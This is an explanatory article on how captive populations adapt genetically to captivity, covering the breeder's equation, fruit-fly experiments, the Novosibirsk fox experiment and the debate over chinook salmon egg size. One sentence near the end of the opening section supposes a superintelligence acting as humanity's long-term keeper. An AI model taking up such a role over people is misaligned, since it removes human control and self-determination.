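# Genetic adaptation to captivity over generations of captive breeding

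## What captive breeding is and what can change in it

Genetic adaptation to captivity is inherited change in a captive population caused by selection for success under captive conditions. It happens in zoos, fish hatcheries, botanic gardens and laboratories, usually unintentionally. Animals that readily feed, mate and raise young in captivity leave more descendants than nervous or fussy ones, so their genes become more common with each generation. This worries conservation biologists because many captive populations are kept for eventual release, and traits that help in captivity are often harmful in the wild.

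### Why people breed wild species in captivity

Biologists call captive breeding ex situ, Latin for "off site", because it takes place outside the species' natural habitat. *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014), from the Species Survival Commission of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN SSC), defines a population as ex situ when people restrict its movements, remove it from many natural ecological processes and manage it to some degree. It adds that selection pressures in these conditions differ from those in a natural habitat, so a population may evolve in captivity from the start. The boundary is not sharp, since a herd in a fenced reserve with winter feed and no predators has much in common with a herd in a zoo.

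Species are usually bred in captivity because habitat loss, hunting, pollution, disease or introduced predators have made the wild unliveable. Hunters had wiped out the last wild Arabian oryx by the early 1970s, but the Phoenix Zoo had started a breeding herd in 1962, and captive-bred oryx were returned to the desert in Oman twenty years later. Frankham (2007), in *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, cites estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 species of land vertebrates may have to be bred in captivity. The decline of amphibians then roughly doubled that number, but zoos and similar institutions had room for about 500 animal species.

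Some species survive only in human care. In *Extinct in the Wild*, Smith, Abeli and colleagues counted 72 of them, 33 animals and 39 plants. They also followed up the 96 species known to have been in that position at some time since 1950. Twelve have wild populations again, including the European bison, and 11 have died out, including the Pinta giant tortoise of the Galápagos.

Fish hatcheries operate on a different scale, mostly to give people more fish to catch. They release nearly 5.5 billion young Pacific salmon each year, according to *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* (Christie, Yin and colleagues, 2026). These fish are important for studying genetic adaptation to captivity because many of them later spawn in rivers alongside wild fish, where researchers can compare the offspring of both.

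Captive breeding of threatened species usually aims at eventual release. A captive population can also serve as insurance against extinction, or give people time to deal with whatever is killing the species in the wild, but Frankham notes that programmes typically try to keep release possible. He cites a 1986 estimate that many species could need 100 to 200 years in captivity before suitable habitat becomes available, which would depend on a fall in the human population. These figures are rough because they rest on an old forecast about people and land. The Socorro dove has already been in captivity for nearly 100 years. Collectors took it from the wild in 1925, and Smith and colleagues estimate that it has since gone through about 37 generations.

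Some species may never return to the wild. The IUCN SSC guidelines allow for ex situ populations of species that have no chance of persisting in the wild in the foreseeable future, for instance because of climate change. Captivity is the only environment such a species has, so keeping it fit for the wild would need a justification other than a planned release.

### Genes, fitness and generations

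A gene variant, or allele, is one version of a gene. Labradors, for example, have a pigment gene with a black version and a brown version. Each dog carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and its pigment is brown only if both copies are the brown version. Biologists call the brown variant recessive because a single copy has no visible effect. A recessive variant can therefore persist unnoticed in a population for a very long time.

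A trait is heritable to the extent that individuals differ in it because their genes differ. The standard measure, heritability (h²), is the share of the variation within a population that is due to additive genetic differences, which are the differences that parents pass on predictably. Darwin, in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication*, published in 1868, gives a homely example. A Mr Tollet of Betley Hall bred only from cows and bulls descended from good milkers, and in eight years he raised his herd's yield for cheese-making by a third. If milk yield were not heritable, choosing the parents would have done nothing. (Darwin mentions no comparison herd, so better feeding may have helped.)

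Fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an individual leaves, and it depends on the environment. Darwin's book also illustrates this with the niata cattle of the South American plains, a breed with upturned jaws. In ordinary seasons they grazed as well as other cattle. But when drought destroyed the pasture between 1827 and 1830, many common cattle survived by browsing on twigs and reeds. The niata were worse at this, and without help from their owners they died first. Their genes put them at a disadvantage only when grass was short, and a keeper supplies grass every year. Fish also show this effect. In work that Christie and colleagues summarise, first-generation hatchery steelhead, a sea-going trout, had 15% lower reproductive success than wild-origin fish when spawning in the wild, but nearly twice their success when spawning in captivity.

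Generation length is the average age of parents when their young are born. Selection works through some individuals leaving more offspring than others, so the change it can cause depends on the number of generations and only indirectly on the number of years. The Socorro dove's history implies a generation length of a little over two and a half years, so it would go through about 75 generations in two centuries of captivity. A species with a generation length of 25 years, close to the human figure, would go through eight in that time.

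Effective population size (Ne) is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. It is nearly always smaller than the head count, often far smaller. A herd of 99 mares and one stallion has an effective size of about four, because every foal has the same father. Milder versions of this imbalance are common in zoos. *Integrating evolution in the management of captive zoo populations*, a review of zoo breeding, notes that a single founder often leaves a disproportionate share of the descendants in mammal studbooks, the pedigree records that zoos keep. Smith and colleagues report that effective size averages 0.26 of the head count across captive populations of threatened animals. They treat 500 as the minimum effective size for maintaining genetic diversity when no new animals can come in from the wild, which at that average ratio means keeping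 more than 1,900 animals. Of the 30 extinct-in-the-wild animal species for which they had figures, six exceed that number and half have fewer than 500 individuals.

Plasticity is a change in an individual's traits caused by its surroundings, without any change in its genes. Flamingos, for example, get their pink color from pigments in their food, so a zoo flamingo on the wrong diet grows pale feathers and turns pink again after the keepers correct its feed. A visitor who compared pale zoo birds with pink wild ones might wrongly conclude that captivity had changed the birds genetically. This mistake is easy to make with less obvious traits because, as *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* points out, captivity routinely produces plastic changes, genetic changes or both.

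Captivity can also keep animals from learning skills they need in the wild. Many young animals learn from their elders or from experience what to eat and what to run from, and in a zoo they may learn neither. Captive-born golden lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil, have done badly after release because they could not climb or forage well, which can happen without any genetic change. Training or a season with experienced companions may restore a lost skill within one lifetime, whereas a shift in the frequency of gene variants takes generations to undo. However, once the last animal that knows a migration route has died, no relative is left to teach it to the young.

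This is why the record of past releases is weaker evidence about genes than it might seem. Frankham collects three surveys of reintroduction projects, and in each of them projects that moved wild-caught animals succeeded more often than projects that released captive-bred ones. The success rates were 75% against 38%, 71% against 50%, and 31% against 13%. But captive-bred animals may fail because they are untrained or unfit, and projects probably use captive stock most often when the species is already in deep trouble. Frankham himself lists genetic adaptation as one of several possible reasons for the generally low success of reintroductions, and isolating its share takes more careful experiments.

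### Four genetic changes

Frankham's review lists four harmful genetic changes that can occur in captivity. The first is loss of genetic diversity. A small number of parents cannot pass on every gene variant, and chance largely decides which ones disappear, a process called genetic drift. The second is inbreeding depression, the lower fitness of offspring whose parents are related. It occurs largely because such offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful recessive variant. The third is the accumulation of new, mildly harmful mutations, because selection against them is weak in a small population and weaker still where food and veterinary care are good. The fourth is genetic adaptation to captivity, the spread of variants that raise fitness under captive conditions.

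Loss of diversity, inbreeding and the build-up of mutations all harm a captive population, and a keeper who watches for long enough may see the harm as small litters or sickly young. Adaptation to captivity is the only one of the four changes that makes the population better at something, so in breeding records it looks like good husbandry. Frankham cites a stock of wild rats that, after 25 generations in captivity, began to breed 55% earlier than at the start and produced almost three times as many litters. The proportion of sterile females fell from 35% to zero. The rats had also become more docile, and the females were much better mothers.

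Rats like these would not necessarily do worse in a hedgerow, since a variant could in principle help in both places, or help in captivity and make no difference outside. Frankham's claim that captive adaptations are overwhelmingly harmful in the wild therefore needs evidence, though he also gives a genetic reason to expect it. On his reading of the evidence, most of the adaptation comes from variants that were rare in the wild population because they were harmful there. That is plausible, since a variant that did well in the wild would probably have been common before anybody caught the founders. The evidence that captive adaptations are harmful in the wild is extensive for fish, and Frankham also cites work on turkeys, amphibians, plants and insects. There is much less evidence from conservation programmes, which his warning is mainly about, and *Offspring survival changes over generations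 of captive breeding*, published more than a decade after his review, still describes the question as underexplored in that setting.

Keeping more animals reduces loss of diversity, inbreeding depression and mutation build-up, which all get worse in small populations, but it also lets the population adapt to captivity more readily. A larger population has more variants for selection to act on, and chance has less effect on the result. Smith and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a population's security and the suitability of its members for release. When Frankham wrote, the recommended methods of managing captive populations dealt directly or indirectly with every item on his list except adaptation.

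These changes can happen without a breeder intending them. Frankham credits Darwin with pointing out in 1868 that natural selection for tameness and other adaptations to captivity was inevitable. Darwin himself was more cautious, writing that natural selection acts on domestic animals to some extent "independently of, and even in opposition to, the will of man". One of his examples is the short-faced tumbler pigeon. Fanciers wanted the shortest possible beak, but by one breeder's account more of the best chicks died in the egg than hatched, because their beaks were too short to break the shell.

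Darwin gave selection a smaller part in tameness than the paraphrase suggests. In successive editions of *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin Online sets side by side, he attributed most or all of one inherited change from extreme wildness to extreme tameness to habit and long confinement. Biologists no longer think that habits acquired in life are inherited in that way. Selection is therefore the most likely cause of inherited tameness, and the remark that Frankham attributes to Darwin is better supported now than it was in 1868.

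Suppose a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human, were humanity's keeper for many generations. Would people change genetically as captive animals do, and if so, would that be a loss?

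## How captivity selects, with or without a breeder's intention

Biologists calculate how captivity changes a population, and how fast, using equations borrowed from livestock breeding. The equations work equally well when nobody is trying to breed for any trait.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose a zoo keeps a herd of antelope in which some animals are more nervous than others. The most nervous tenth panic whenever a keeper comes near and never breed, while the rest all breed equally well. The parents of the next generation are then slightly calmer, on average, than the herd as a whole. The gap between the two averages is the selection differential, S. If nervousness follows a bell curve, S in this herd is about 0.2 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. In a bell curve about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

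The young do not inherit the whole of this gap, because some of the parents were calm for reasons that had nothing to do with their genes, such as an uneventful first year. If the heritability of nervousness is 0.3, the young inherit 30% of the gap. The breeder's equation puts this in general form:

R = h²S

R, the response to selection, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. For the antelope it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for any keeper to notice.

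A breeder's wishes affect the response (R) only through the selection differential (S). Mr Tollet produced a differential by choosing to breed from the descendants of good milkers, and panic produces one among the antelope. If heritability and the differential are the same in both cases, the response is too. This happens even when every animal breeds, as long as some leave more young than others, which is why S weights parents by their number of offspring.

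The equation can mislead when an animal's surroundings make it both calmer and more fertile. Antelope in a quiet corner of the zoo might be calmer than those beside the café and also raise more calves. The parents would again be calmer than average, so S would be positive, but their genes might be no different from the rest of the herd's, and then the calves would not inherit the extra calmness. Breeding records alone cannot rule out this possibility.

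### Adding up the generations

Frankham extends the equation to t generations in captivity. The response in the first generation is h²S. After that it shrinks, because genetic drift removes on average a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the genetic variation in each generation, and heritability falls with it. The cumulative response is

h²S × Σ (1 − 1/(2Ne))^(i−1), summed from i = 1 to i = t.

With an effective population size of 50, drift removes 1% of the variation per generation, so each step is 99% as large as the one before. For the antelope, twenty steps add up to 1.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.19 at an effective size of 500. Although no single step is large enough to notice, the average animal in the smaller herd would by then be calmer than about 86% of the founding generation.

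The table gives the cumulative response, in standard deviations, for the same heritability and selection differential.

| Effective population size | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 3.80 |
| 500 | 1.19 | 5.71 |

Larger populations adapt more to captivity, but the effect of size is modest over twenty generations. Raising the effective population size from 50 to 500 increases the genetic change by only 9%, whereas doubling the selection differential would double the change. Over a hundred generations, the same tenfold increase in size adds about 50%.

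The formula assumes that selection is equally strong in every generation and that only drift removes genetic variation, with no mutation or newcomers from the wild to replace it. The first assumption would fail fairly soon for the antelope. Once the herd's average has moved by 1.09 standard deviations, fewer than one animal in a hundred is still nervous enough to panic, so S is almost zero. Selection lasts longer where animals compete, because some will always leave more young than others. Even so, the figures for 100 generations are probably too high, and they are more useful for comparing populations than for predicting what any of them will look like.

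Frankham finds experimental support for each of the formula's main predictions. In one experiment, an outbred population of fruit flies adapted to captivity about twice as much as a population with an inbreeding coefficient of 0.59, which should have lost 59% of its genetic variation. The formula predicts a ratio of about 2.4. Stronger selection also speeds adaptation. Flies in extremely crowded conditions gained 12.5% in fitness per generation over eight generations, compared with 9% under modest crowding. Flies kept at one pair to a vial, on food laced with copper sulphate, gained only 0.7% per generation, and equalising their family sizes halved that gain. The evidence on population size is less direct because it comes from deliberate selection experiments on fruit flies, mice, flour beetles and maize, in which larger populations responded more over the medium to long term.

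### How large the gains have been

Researchers cannot easily experiment on threatened species, so much of the evidence comes from fruit flies (*Drosophila*). Frankham and Loebel (1992), in *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations*, reported that a population kept under extreme crowding doubled its fitness in captivity, relative to wild flies, in about eight generations. *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity* describes a longer experiment under fairly benign conditions, in which fitness rose to 3.33 times its initial level over 87 generations. (Frankham's review gives this as a threefold increase over 84 generations.) Half of the eventual gain came within 15 generations and 95% within 67, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.38 times the initial fitness.

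Drift alone would flatten the curve that quickly only in a population with an effective size of about 11. Such a small population would probably have been too inbred to triple its fitness. It seems more likely that selection used up the helpful variation, an effect the formula leaves out.

The best-known case in a mammal is the rats described earlier, which the biologist Helen King kept for 14 years, or 25 generations. Frankham (1999), in *Quantitative genetics in conservation biology*, gives her results in absolute numbers. A female's reproductive life lengthened from 204 to 440 days, and her litters increased from 3.7 to 10. Females also had their first litter 147 days sooner. Together with the 55% reduction given in the later review, this implies that they first gave birth at about four months old instead of about nine. Frankham mentions no comparison stock, so better feeding or handling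 in the later years may account for part of the improvement.

The largest figure in Frankham's review is for the large white butterfly. A strain kept in captivity for 100 to 150 generations had about 13 times the fecundity of a newly caught wild strain. Williams and Hoffman (2009), in *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs*, add that the wild strain had bred for one generation in the same conditions, which makes the comparison fairer than one with butterflies straight from a field. The difference still partly reflects how badly wild butterflies do in a cage, and an average gain of only about 2% per generation would produce it. Nobody compared the two strains outdoors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the captive butterflies had become worse at living in the wild.

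These species all breed faster than a zoo antelope. A fly can leave hundreds of offspring or none, so the selection differential can be very large. It can't be nearly as large in an animal that has one calf a year. Frankham (1999) notes that endangered species tend to have low reproductive rates, little genetic diversity and long generations, all of which slow evolution. The fly results are therefore a better guide to the pattern of adaptation than to its speed in a zoo.

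### Which gene variants spread

A population can double its fitness in eight generations only if its founders already carry the useful variants, because helpful new mutations arise too rarely to appear in time. According to Frankham, most of these variants were rare in the wild because they were harmful there.

Wild populations always contain such variants. Mutation keeps producing them while selection removes them, so each settles at a low frequency. If a harmful mutation arises once in every 100,000 gene copies and reduces each carrier's fitness by 1%, its frequency settles at about one in 1,000. But an animal has thousands of genes, so even a small group of founders will carry many of these variants.

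Most of these variants are also partly recessive, meaning that one copy has some effect but less than half the effect of two. If a variant has a frequency of 1%, about 2% of animals carry one copy and only one in 10,000 carries two. If the variant were fully recessive, selection could act only on the animals with two copies, and the variant would hardly spread in captivity however useful it was there. A partly recessive variant also has a weak effect in animals with one copy, which is enough for selection to start raising its frequency once captivity makes the harmful variant advantageous. The process speeds up as animals with two copies become common. This calculation assumes that the variant is partly recessive in captivity too, and Frankham notes that there is little evidence on this.

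Selection can also act on some variants that were already common in the wild, such as those in genes where animals with two different versions are the fittest, but Frankham judges that such genes are few.

This account of rare variants could be circular, because Frankham infers that they were harmful in the wild partly from how badly captive populations do on release. The explanation would be stronger if researchers had seen the variants spread in captivity, and in a few cases they have. In captive olive fruit flies, a variant of an enzyme that processes alcohol rose from a frequency of 1% to about 40%. In screwworm flies, a livestock pest, captivity favoured a rare variant with lower enzyme activity that made the flies worse at flying. Researchers have also found that some defective variants that are rare in wild fish populations are more common in hatchery fish.

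Frankham draws more general evidence from crosses between separate populations of fruit flies, reported in *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* (2002). After 50 generations in captivity, crosses between the populations were less fit under captive conditions than their parents, which suggests that each population had adapted through partly different variants. That would be surprising if the variants were common at the start, but a population can easily lose a rare variant or start without it. A group of 20 founders has only about a one in three chance of including a variant with a frequency of 1%. Under conditions meant to imitate the wild, crosses between such populations were fitter than their parents, probably because each population had accumulated double copies of recessive variants that were harmful in those conditions, and a crossed fly inherits only a single copy of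 most of them.

When a rare variant spreads quickly, neighbouring stretches of the chromosome spread with it, and diversity in that region falls. Frankham and colleagues (2010), in *Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites*, looked for this effect at eight stretches of non-coding DNA in 23 captive fruit-fly populations. Frankham's earlier review, which cited the data before publication, reports that seven of the eight had lost diversity faster than drift would explain. This is fairly strong evidence about fruit flies, although the crosses and the DNA results both come from Frankham's own research group. For mammals and birds, the role of rare variants is still mostly inferred from theory.

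### When a gain in captivity costs fitness in the wild

Geneticists often treat fitness in captivity and fitness in the wild as two separate traits, and ask how far the same variants affect both. If variants that help in captivity also tend to help in the wild, as those that improve immune response might, the genetic correlation is positive and captive selection would improve a population for release. If the correlation is zero, captive selection does not change fitness in the wild. If it is negative, captive selection lowers fitness in the wild as it raises fitness in captivity.

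The antelope would face a trade-off, because an animal that bolts from every approaching figure mates less in a zoo but may survive longer where there are lions. By contrast, a variant that helped them digest zoo pellets might be useless on the savannah without being harmful. A herd could acquire many such variants and still be as fit for the wild as its founders were. It would be less fit than its wild relatives only if they had meanwhile adapted to something new, such as a disease.

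To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test the same population in both settings. Frankham's 1999 paper reports such a test on fruit-fly populations with effective sizes from 25 to 500. The populations spent 50 generations in captivity before the experimenters moved them into crowded, competitive conditions that simulated the wild. There, every population's fitness was at least 67% lower than that of wild flies. Inbreeding could explain much of the loss in the smallest populations. But drift removes only about 5% of genetic variation in 50 generations at an effective size of 500, and populations of that size still lost fitness at 1.7% per generation. Frankham's group attributed this loss to genetic adaptation to captivity, though the build-up of new harmful mutations is a possible alternative.

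Results from crowded bottles may not hold outdoors, but there is some outdoor evidence from insects bred and released to control pests. Frankham cites a 1980 study which found that such programmes succeeded less often the longer the insects had been in captivity, though inbreeding may also have contributed to the failures. The screwworm variant is a clearer example of a trade-off, because a single change both spread in captivity and impaired flight.

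### Taming, deliberate breeding and domestication

Taming changes an individual animal during its own life. A hand-reared antelope calf may follow its keeper around, but its own calves will be as wary as any others if the herd raises them. Taming is a form of plasticity, so a keeper has to start again with every generation.

Breeders change a population deliberately when they choose parents for a trait, but selection can also change traits that no one has in mind. Deliberate and unintended selection often happen together. A zoo that picks a male for his pedigree may end up using his calmer brother because the first male injured himself in the transport crate. Frankham's review describes genetic adaptation to captivity as a result of natural selection, while Williams and Hoffman count natural and artificial selection as joint causes. The broader wording seems better because it is often impossible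 to tell which kind of selection removed an animal from the breeding population.

Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, argues that most definitions centre on human intentions and so neglect unconscious selection. He defines domestication as a relationship in which one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services, which allows for nonhuman keepers such as ants that farm fungi. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, also drop the requirement of human control. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to a human-made niche, and call a population domestic only when it cannot sustain itself outside that niche. Brookshire (2025), reporting on the debate for *National Geographic*, notes that this definition includes bedbugs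 but excludes horses and pigs, presumably because both do well when feral.

Under the 2025 definition, a zoo population that is adapting to captivity has begun domestication, even if its keepers are trying to prevent it, though the process might take a very long time to finish. Domestication seems to leave much of an animal's behaviour intact. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of animals kept for fur, it mostly changes how readily a behaviour is triggered. Domestic chickens, for example, still want to perch and dust-bathe. When researchers selected red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, for reduced fear of people, the birds became calmer and explored less but remained as keen to perch and dust-bathe.

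### The Novosibirsk foxes

The most famous attempt to domesticate an animal began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know why so many domestic mammals have floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats, which their wild relatives mostly lack. He suspected that early herders and hunters had selected only for tameness, and that the other traits followed because the genes that govern fear also affect how the body develops. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, describes it in *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999).

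Belyaev started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. The experimenters selected only for tameness. They tested each pup monthly, from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They then assigned the pup to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined for attention. By the 1990s the team was letting no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed.

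Trut's team tried to keep taming from affecting the results. They did not train the foxes, which spent most of their lives in cages and had only brief, timed contact with people. They also gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between mothers of different temperaments, to see whether a pup would take after its genetic mother or the one who raised it. They concluded that genes account for about 35% of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people.

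Tameness increased quickly. By the sixth generation the team needed a new class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. These made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. Stress hormones also fell. After 12 generations, their level in the foxes' blood was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by the thirtieth it had halved again. According to Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, the experiment had reached 58 generations by early 2017.

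The breeder's equation helps explain this speed. If the team had always picked the tamest animals, and tameness followed a bell curve, breeding from 5% of males and 20% of females would give a selection differential of about 1.7 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.35, the response would be about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, ten times the response in the antelope herd. The real figure was probably lower, because scoring was imperfect. No conservation programme selects nearly as strongly on temperament, so the foxes are a poor guide to how fast a zoo population would become tame by accident.

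The other traits also appeared, first white patches in the eighth to tenth generations, then floppy ears and curled tails. Trut took them as support for Belyaev's idea. She was clear that the founders were farm foxes, already tamer than wild ones, but textbooks and popular accounts have often presented the experiment as a repeat of domestication from wild animals.

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced those founders to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had farmed foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs from the island to set up fox farming in Russia. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, showed Canadian ancestry in all 24 of the experiment's foxes tested. The island's breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and old photographs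 show a Canadian fox with a white-spotted coat and one floppy ear. These traits therefore existed before Belyaev selected any foxes for tameness.

In Novosibirsk, white patches occurred in 12% of the foxes selected for tameness and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were late to stand up were nearly as rare in the selected foxes (0.23%) as in the unselected ones (0.17%). Lord and colleagues point out that the fox population was small and had passed through at least three episodes in which a few animals founded a new group, so chance could have produced even large differences. They also found no evidence that the tamest foxes within the selected population were the ones with white patches or curled tails. However, such an association would be hard to detect because most of the selected foxes were in the top class for tameness.

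Wright and colleagues (2020) replied in *Defining the domestication syndrome* that the critics had raised valid points about the foxes' origins but had used criteria that were too restrictive. They still think that domestic animals share a small core of traits, though they agree there is little evidence that the same genes cause both tameness and the other traits. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait that domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it by definition. They argue that researchers studying the other traits have often compared domestic animals with the wrong wild relative. For example, one study of brain size compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are themselves descended from early domestic horses.

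This dispute does not affect the main result. Selection made the foxes much tamer, and the fostering and embryo experiments show that the difference was partly genetic. The evidence that floppy ears and white patches accompany tameness is much weaker, so there is little reason to expect them in a zoo population just because it is growing calmer.

The foxes' Canadian history is also an example of selection that nobody planned. Early attempts to breed foxes in captivity mostly failed because the animals would not mate or the females ate their young. Lord and colleagues found no record that the island's farmers bred for friendliness. Yet experts of the time noticed that docile foxes were more fertile, and by the 1920s the farm foxes were unusually friendly. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, so a fearful fox would tend to leave fewer pups whatever its owner wanted. This explanation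 fits an early study from Novosibirsk, in which the less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early.

This sort of selection may be strongest just after capture. Trut's group also tried to domesticate river otters and grey rats. Only eight of 50 wild-caught otters contributed to the next generation, and all eight had weak defensive reactions. Only 14% of the wild-caught rats had young that lived to adulthood. If temperament alone had determined which otters bred, the selection differential would have been about 1.5 standard deviations. At a heritability of 0.3, one generation would then have changed the otters as much as seven or eight generations changed the antelope. Age, injury and chance must also have kept some otters from breeding, so the true response would have been smaller.

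## Relaxed selection, new mutations, inbreeding and drift

A captive population can become less fit for the wild without getting any better at living in captivity. Harmful variants may spread because selection no longer removes them, or because the population is small and its members are closely related. When released animals do badly, biologists need to know how much of the damage came from these processes rather than from adaptation to captivity, because the remedies differ.

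### Relaxed selection and the size of salmon eggs

Relaxed selection is the weakening in captivity of a selection pressure that acts in the wild. For example, lions kill slower antelope in the wild but not in zoos. If slow and fast antelope breed equally well in a zoo, the selection differential for speed is zero, and the herd's average speed declines only as new mutations accumulate. But if faster antelope breed less well, for instance because muscular females have fewer calves, the herd starts to become slower as soon as predation stops.

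The best-known example of this faster kind of change is egg size in chinook salmon. A female can lay many small eggs or fewer large ones. In a river, small eggs and small young die more often, which offsets the advantage of laying more eggs. A hatchery keeps most eggs alive, so small eggs lose much of their disadvantage.

Heath, Heath and colleagues (2003), in *Rapid Evolution of Egg Size in Captive Salmon*, measured both sides of this trade-off at a commercial salmon farm in British Columbia. They multiplied the survival of eggs of a given mass by the number of such eggs a female lays for her weight. With w as the mass of an egg in grams, the result was

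maternal fitness = 2505w^0.41 − 4450w^1.41

This curve peaks at 0.16 g. The farm's fish laid eggs averaging 0.27 g in 1988, three years after the stock was founded, so selection at the farm should have favoured smaller ones. By 2001 the average had fallen by about a quarter, to 0.20 g. Zimmer (2003), reporting on the work in *Science*, says this decline took four generations. The females' body mass had not changed. Between 1996 and 2000 the average number of eggs per female rose by about 10%, from 3,590 to 3,960. Heath and colleagues estimated that if these fish returned to the wild, 24% fewer of their eggs would survive. Because the fish also lay more eggs, the net loss in maternal fitness would be only about 6%.

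Relaxed selection made it possible for the eggs to shrink, but if the change was genetic, it was also an adaptation to captivity. Small eggs would have spread because females that laid them had more surviving young at the farm.

Heath and colleagues had two reasons to think that the farm fish's smaller eggs were genetic. First, a comparison of 50 mothers with 109 daughters gave egg mass a heritability of 0.26. Second, when they crossed farm fish, whose eggs averaged 0.208 g, with wild fish, whose eggs averaged 0.271 g, the hybrids laid eggs of about 0.23 g. If living on a farm were the whole explanation, hybrids kept there should have laid eggs as small as the farm fish did. However, the wild fish came from a different river system than the farm's founders, so some of the inherited difference could have existed before farming began.

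### The dispute over the salmon

*Science* published two critical comments later in 2003. In one, Fleming and colleagues argued that plasticity could account for much of the change, since the size of a female salmon's eggs depends heavily on how she grew. In *Response to Comment on "Rapid Evolution of Egg Size in Captive Salmon" (I)*, Fox and Heath (2003) agreed that moving fish from a river to a hatchery probably shifts their egg size, and that nobody had measured the founders' eggs. But they would expect most of that shift in the first generation, and the eggs had kept shrinking throughout the study even though the farm's water supply and sea pens had stayed much the same.

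Later work on steelhead supports both sides. Marston, in *Hatchery Selection and the Effects of Egg Size on Steelhead Growth*, summarises a study by Camille Leblanc and colleagues in which females with wild parents laid noticeably smaller eggs after one generation in a hatchery. The researchers suggested that females who grow quickly when young put less into each egg. This is the kind of plastic effect Fleming described, and it appeared immediately, as Fox and Heath said it should.

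The fitted curve gives another reason to doubt that selection caused the whole decline at the farm. On this curve, a female with 0.20 g eggs leaves only about 10% more surviving young than a female with 0.27 g eggs. With a heritability of 0.26, the breeder's equation requires a selection differential of nearly 0.07 g per generation to shrink eggs by 0.07 g in four generations. In the first generation, the parents would have had to average 0.20 g eggs in a population averaging 0.27 g, and a 10% advantage is far too small to produce that difference. Heath and colleagues calculated that selection must have been exceptionally strong, in the top 3% of estimates from natural populations, and attributed it to intense selection for egg number. Unless the farm also favoured small eggs in some way the curve omits, part of the decline was probably plastic.

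In the other comment, Terry Beacham of Canada's fisheries department argued that egg sizes should be corrected for body size, and reported that eggs at a second chinook farm had not shrunk over ten years. Heath, Moya-Laraño and Fox (2003), in *Response to Comment on "Rapid Evolution of Egg Size in Captive Salmon" (II)*, answered that Beacham had not given the age or size of the second farm's fish, and that older or bigger females could have hidden a decline. This is possible, but the evidence for the main result still comes from only one farm.

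Heath and colleagues also looked for the effect in rivers where hatcheries add to the wild population. They used government records from four Vancouver Island rivers and measured each programme by the share of returning females that the hatchery spawned. Egg size fell significantly where that share was 43% and 28%, but not where it was 16% and 4%. In one of the two rivers where egg size fell, most of the fall came within a single generation, and in the other much of it came within four years. Fox and Heath accepted that a change in the environment could explain both patterns and that the river data were not conclusive. Heath, Moya-Laraño and Fox reanalysed Beacham's size-corrected figures for three rivers and found a clear overall decline, but a decline over time can't show whether genes or the environment caused it.

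Frankham therefore overstates this work when he cites it as showing that releases of the captive stock reduced egg size in wild populations. The well-documented decline was in a commercial farm's stock, and the rivers had separate hatchery programmes.

Malick, Losee and colleagues (2023), in *Fecundity trends of Chinook salmon in the Pacific Northwest*, examined 43 hatchery stocks in Washington State and found that the number of eggs per female fell by an average of 19% between 2009 and 2017. The fish had become shorter, and each millimetre of lost length meant about eight fewer eggs. The decline suggests that any hatchery selection for more eggs was too weak to offset the effect of smaller body size. It doesn't refute Heath's explanation, because shorter fish might still lay more eggs for their size than their ancestors did.

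### How new mutations build up

Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation, and s the fraction by which each one lowers fitness. In a large wild population, selection removes these mutations as fast as they appear once each individual carries an average of U/s of them. Lynch and O'Hely (2001) think U is probably close to 1 in vertebrates (*Captive breeding and the genetic fitness of natural populations*). If s is 0.025, the average animal carries about 40 harmful mutations.

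If harmful new mutations had no effect in captivity, each generation would add one more per animal, and fitness in the wild would fall by about 2.5% per generation. Fitness in captivity would stay the same, so keepers would not notice the decline. A larger population would not prevent it, because every animal brings its own new mutations.

In a small population, harmful mutations can build up even if selection is not relaxed. Chance has more influence than weak selection on which variants survive, so some mildly harmful ones completely replace the normal version, a process called fixation. Fixation of these variants also lowers fitness in captivity if they are harmful there, and a larger population helps prevent it.

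Lynch and O'Hely modelled what happens to a wild population that regularly receives captive-bred animals, a practice known as supplementation. In simplified notation, let a be the share of the wild population's breeders that were born in captivity, and b the share of the captive population's breeders that were born in the wild. A gene variant passes back and forth between the two populations, and if captivity shelters animals completely, selection acts on it only during its time in the wild. Both populations are assumed to be large. The wild population eventually loses a fraction L of its original fitness:

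L = 1 − e^(−Ua/b)

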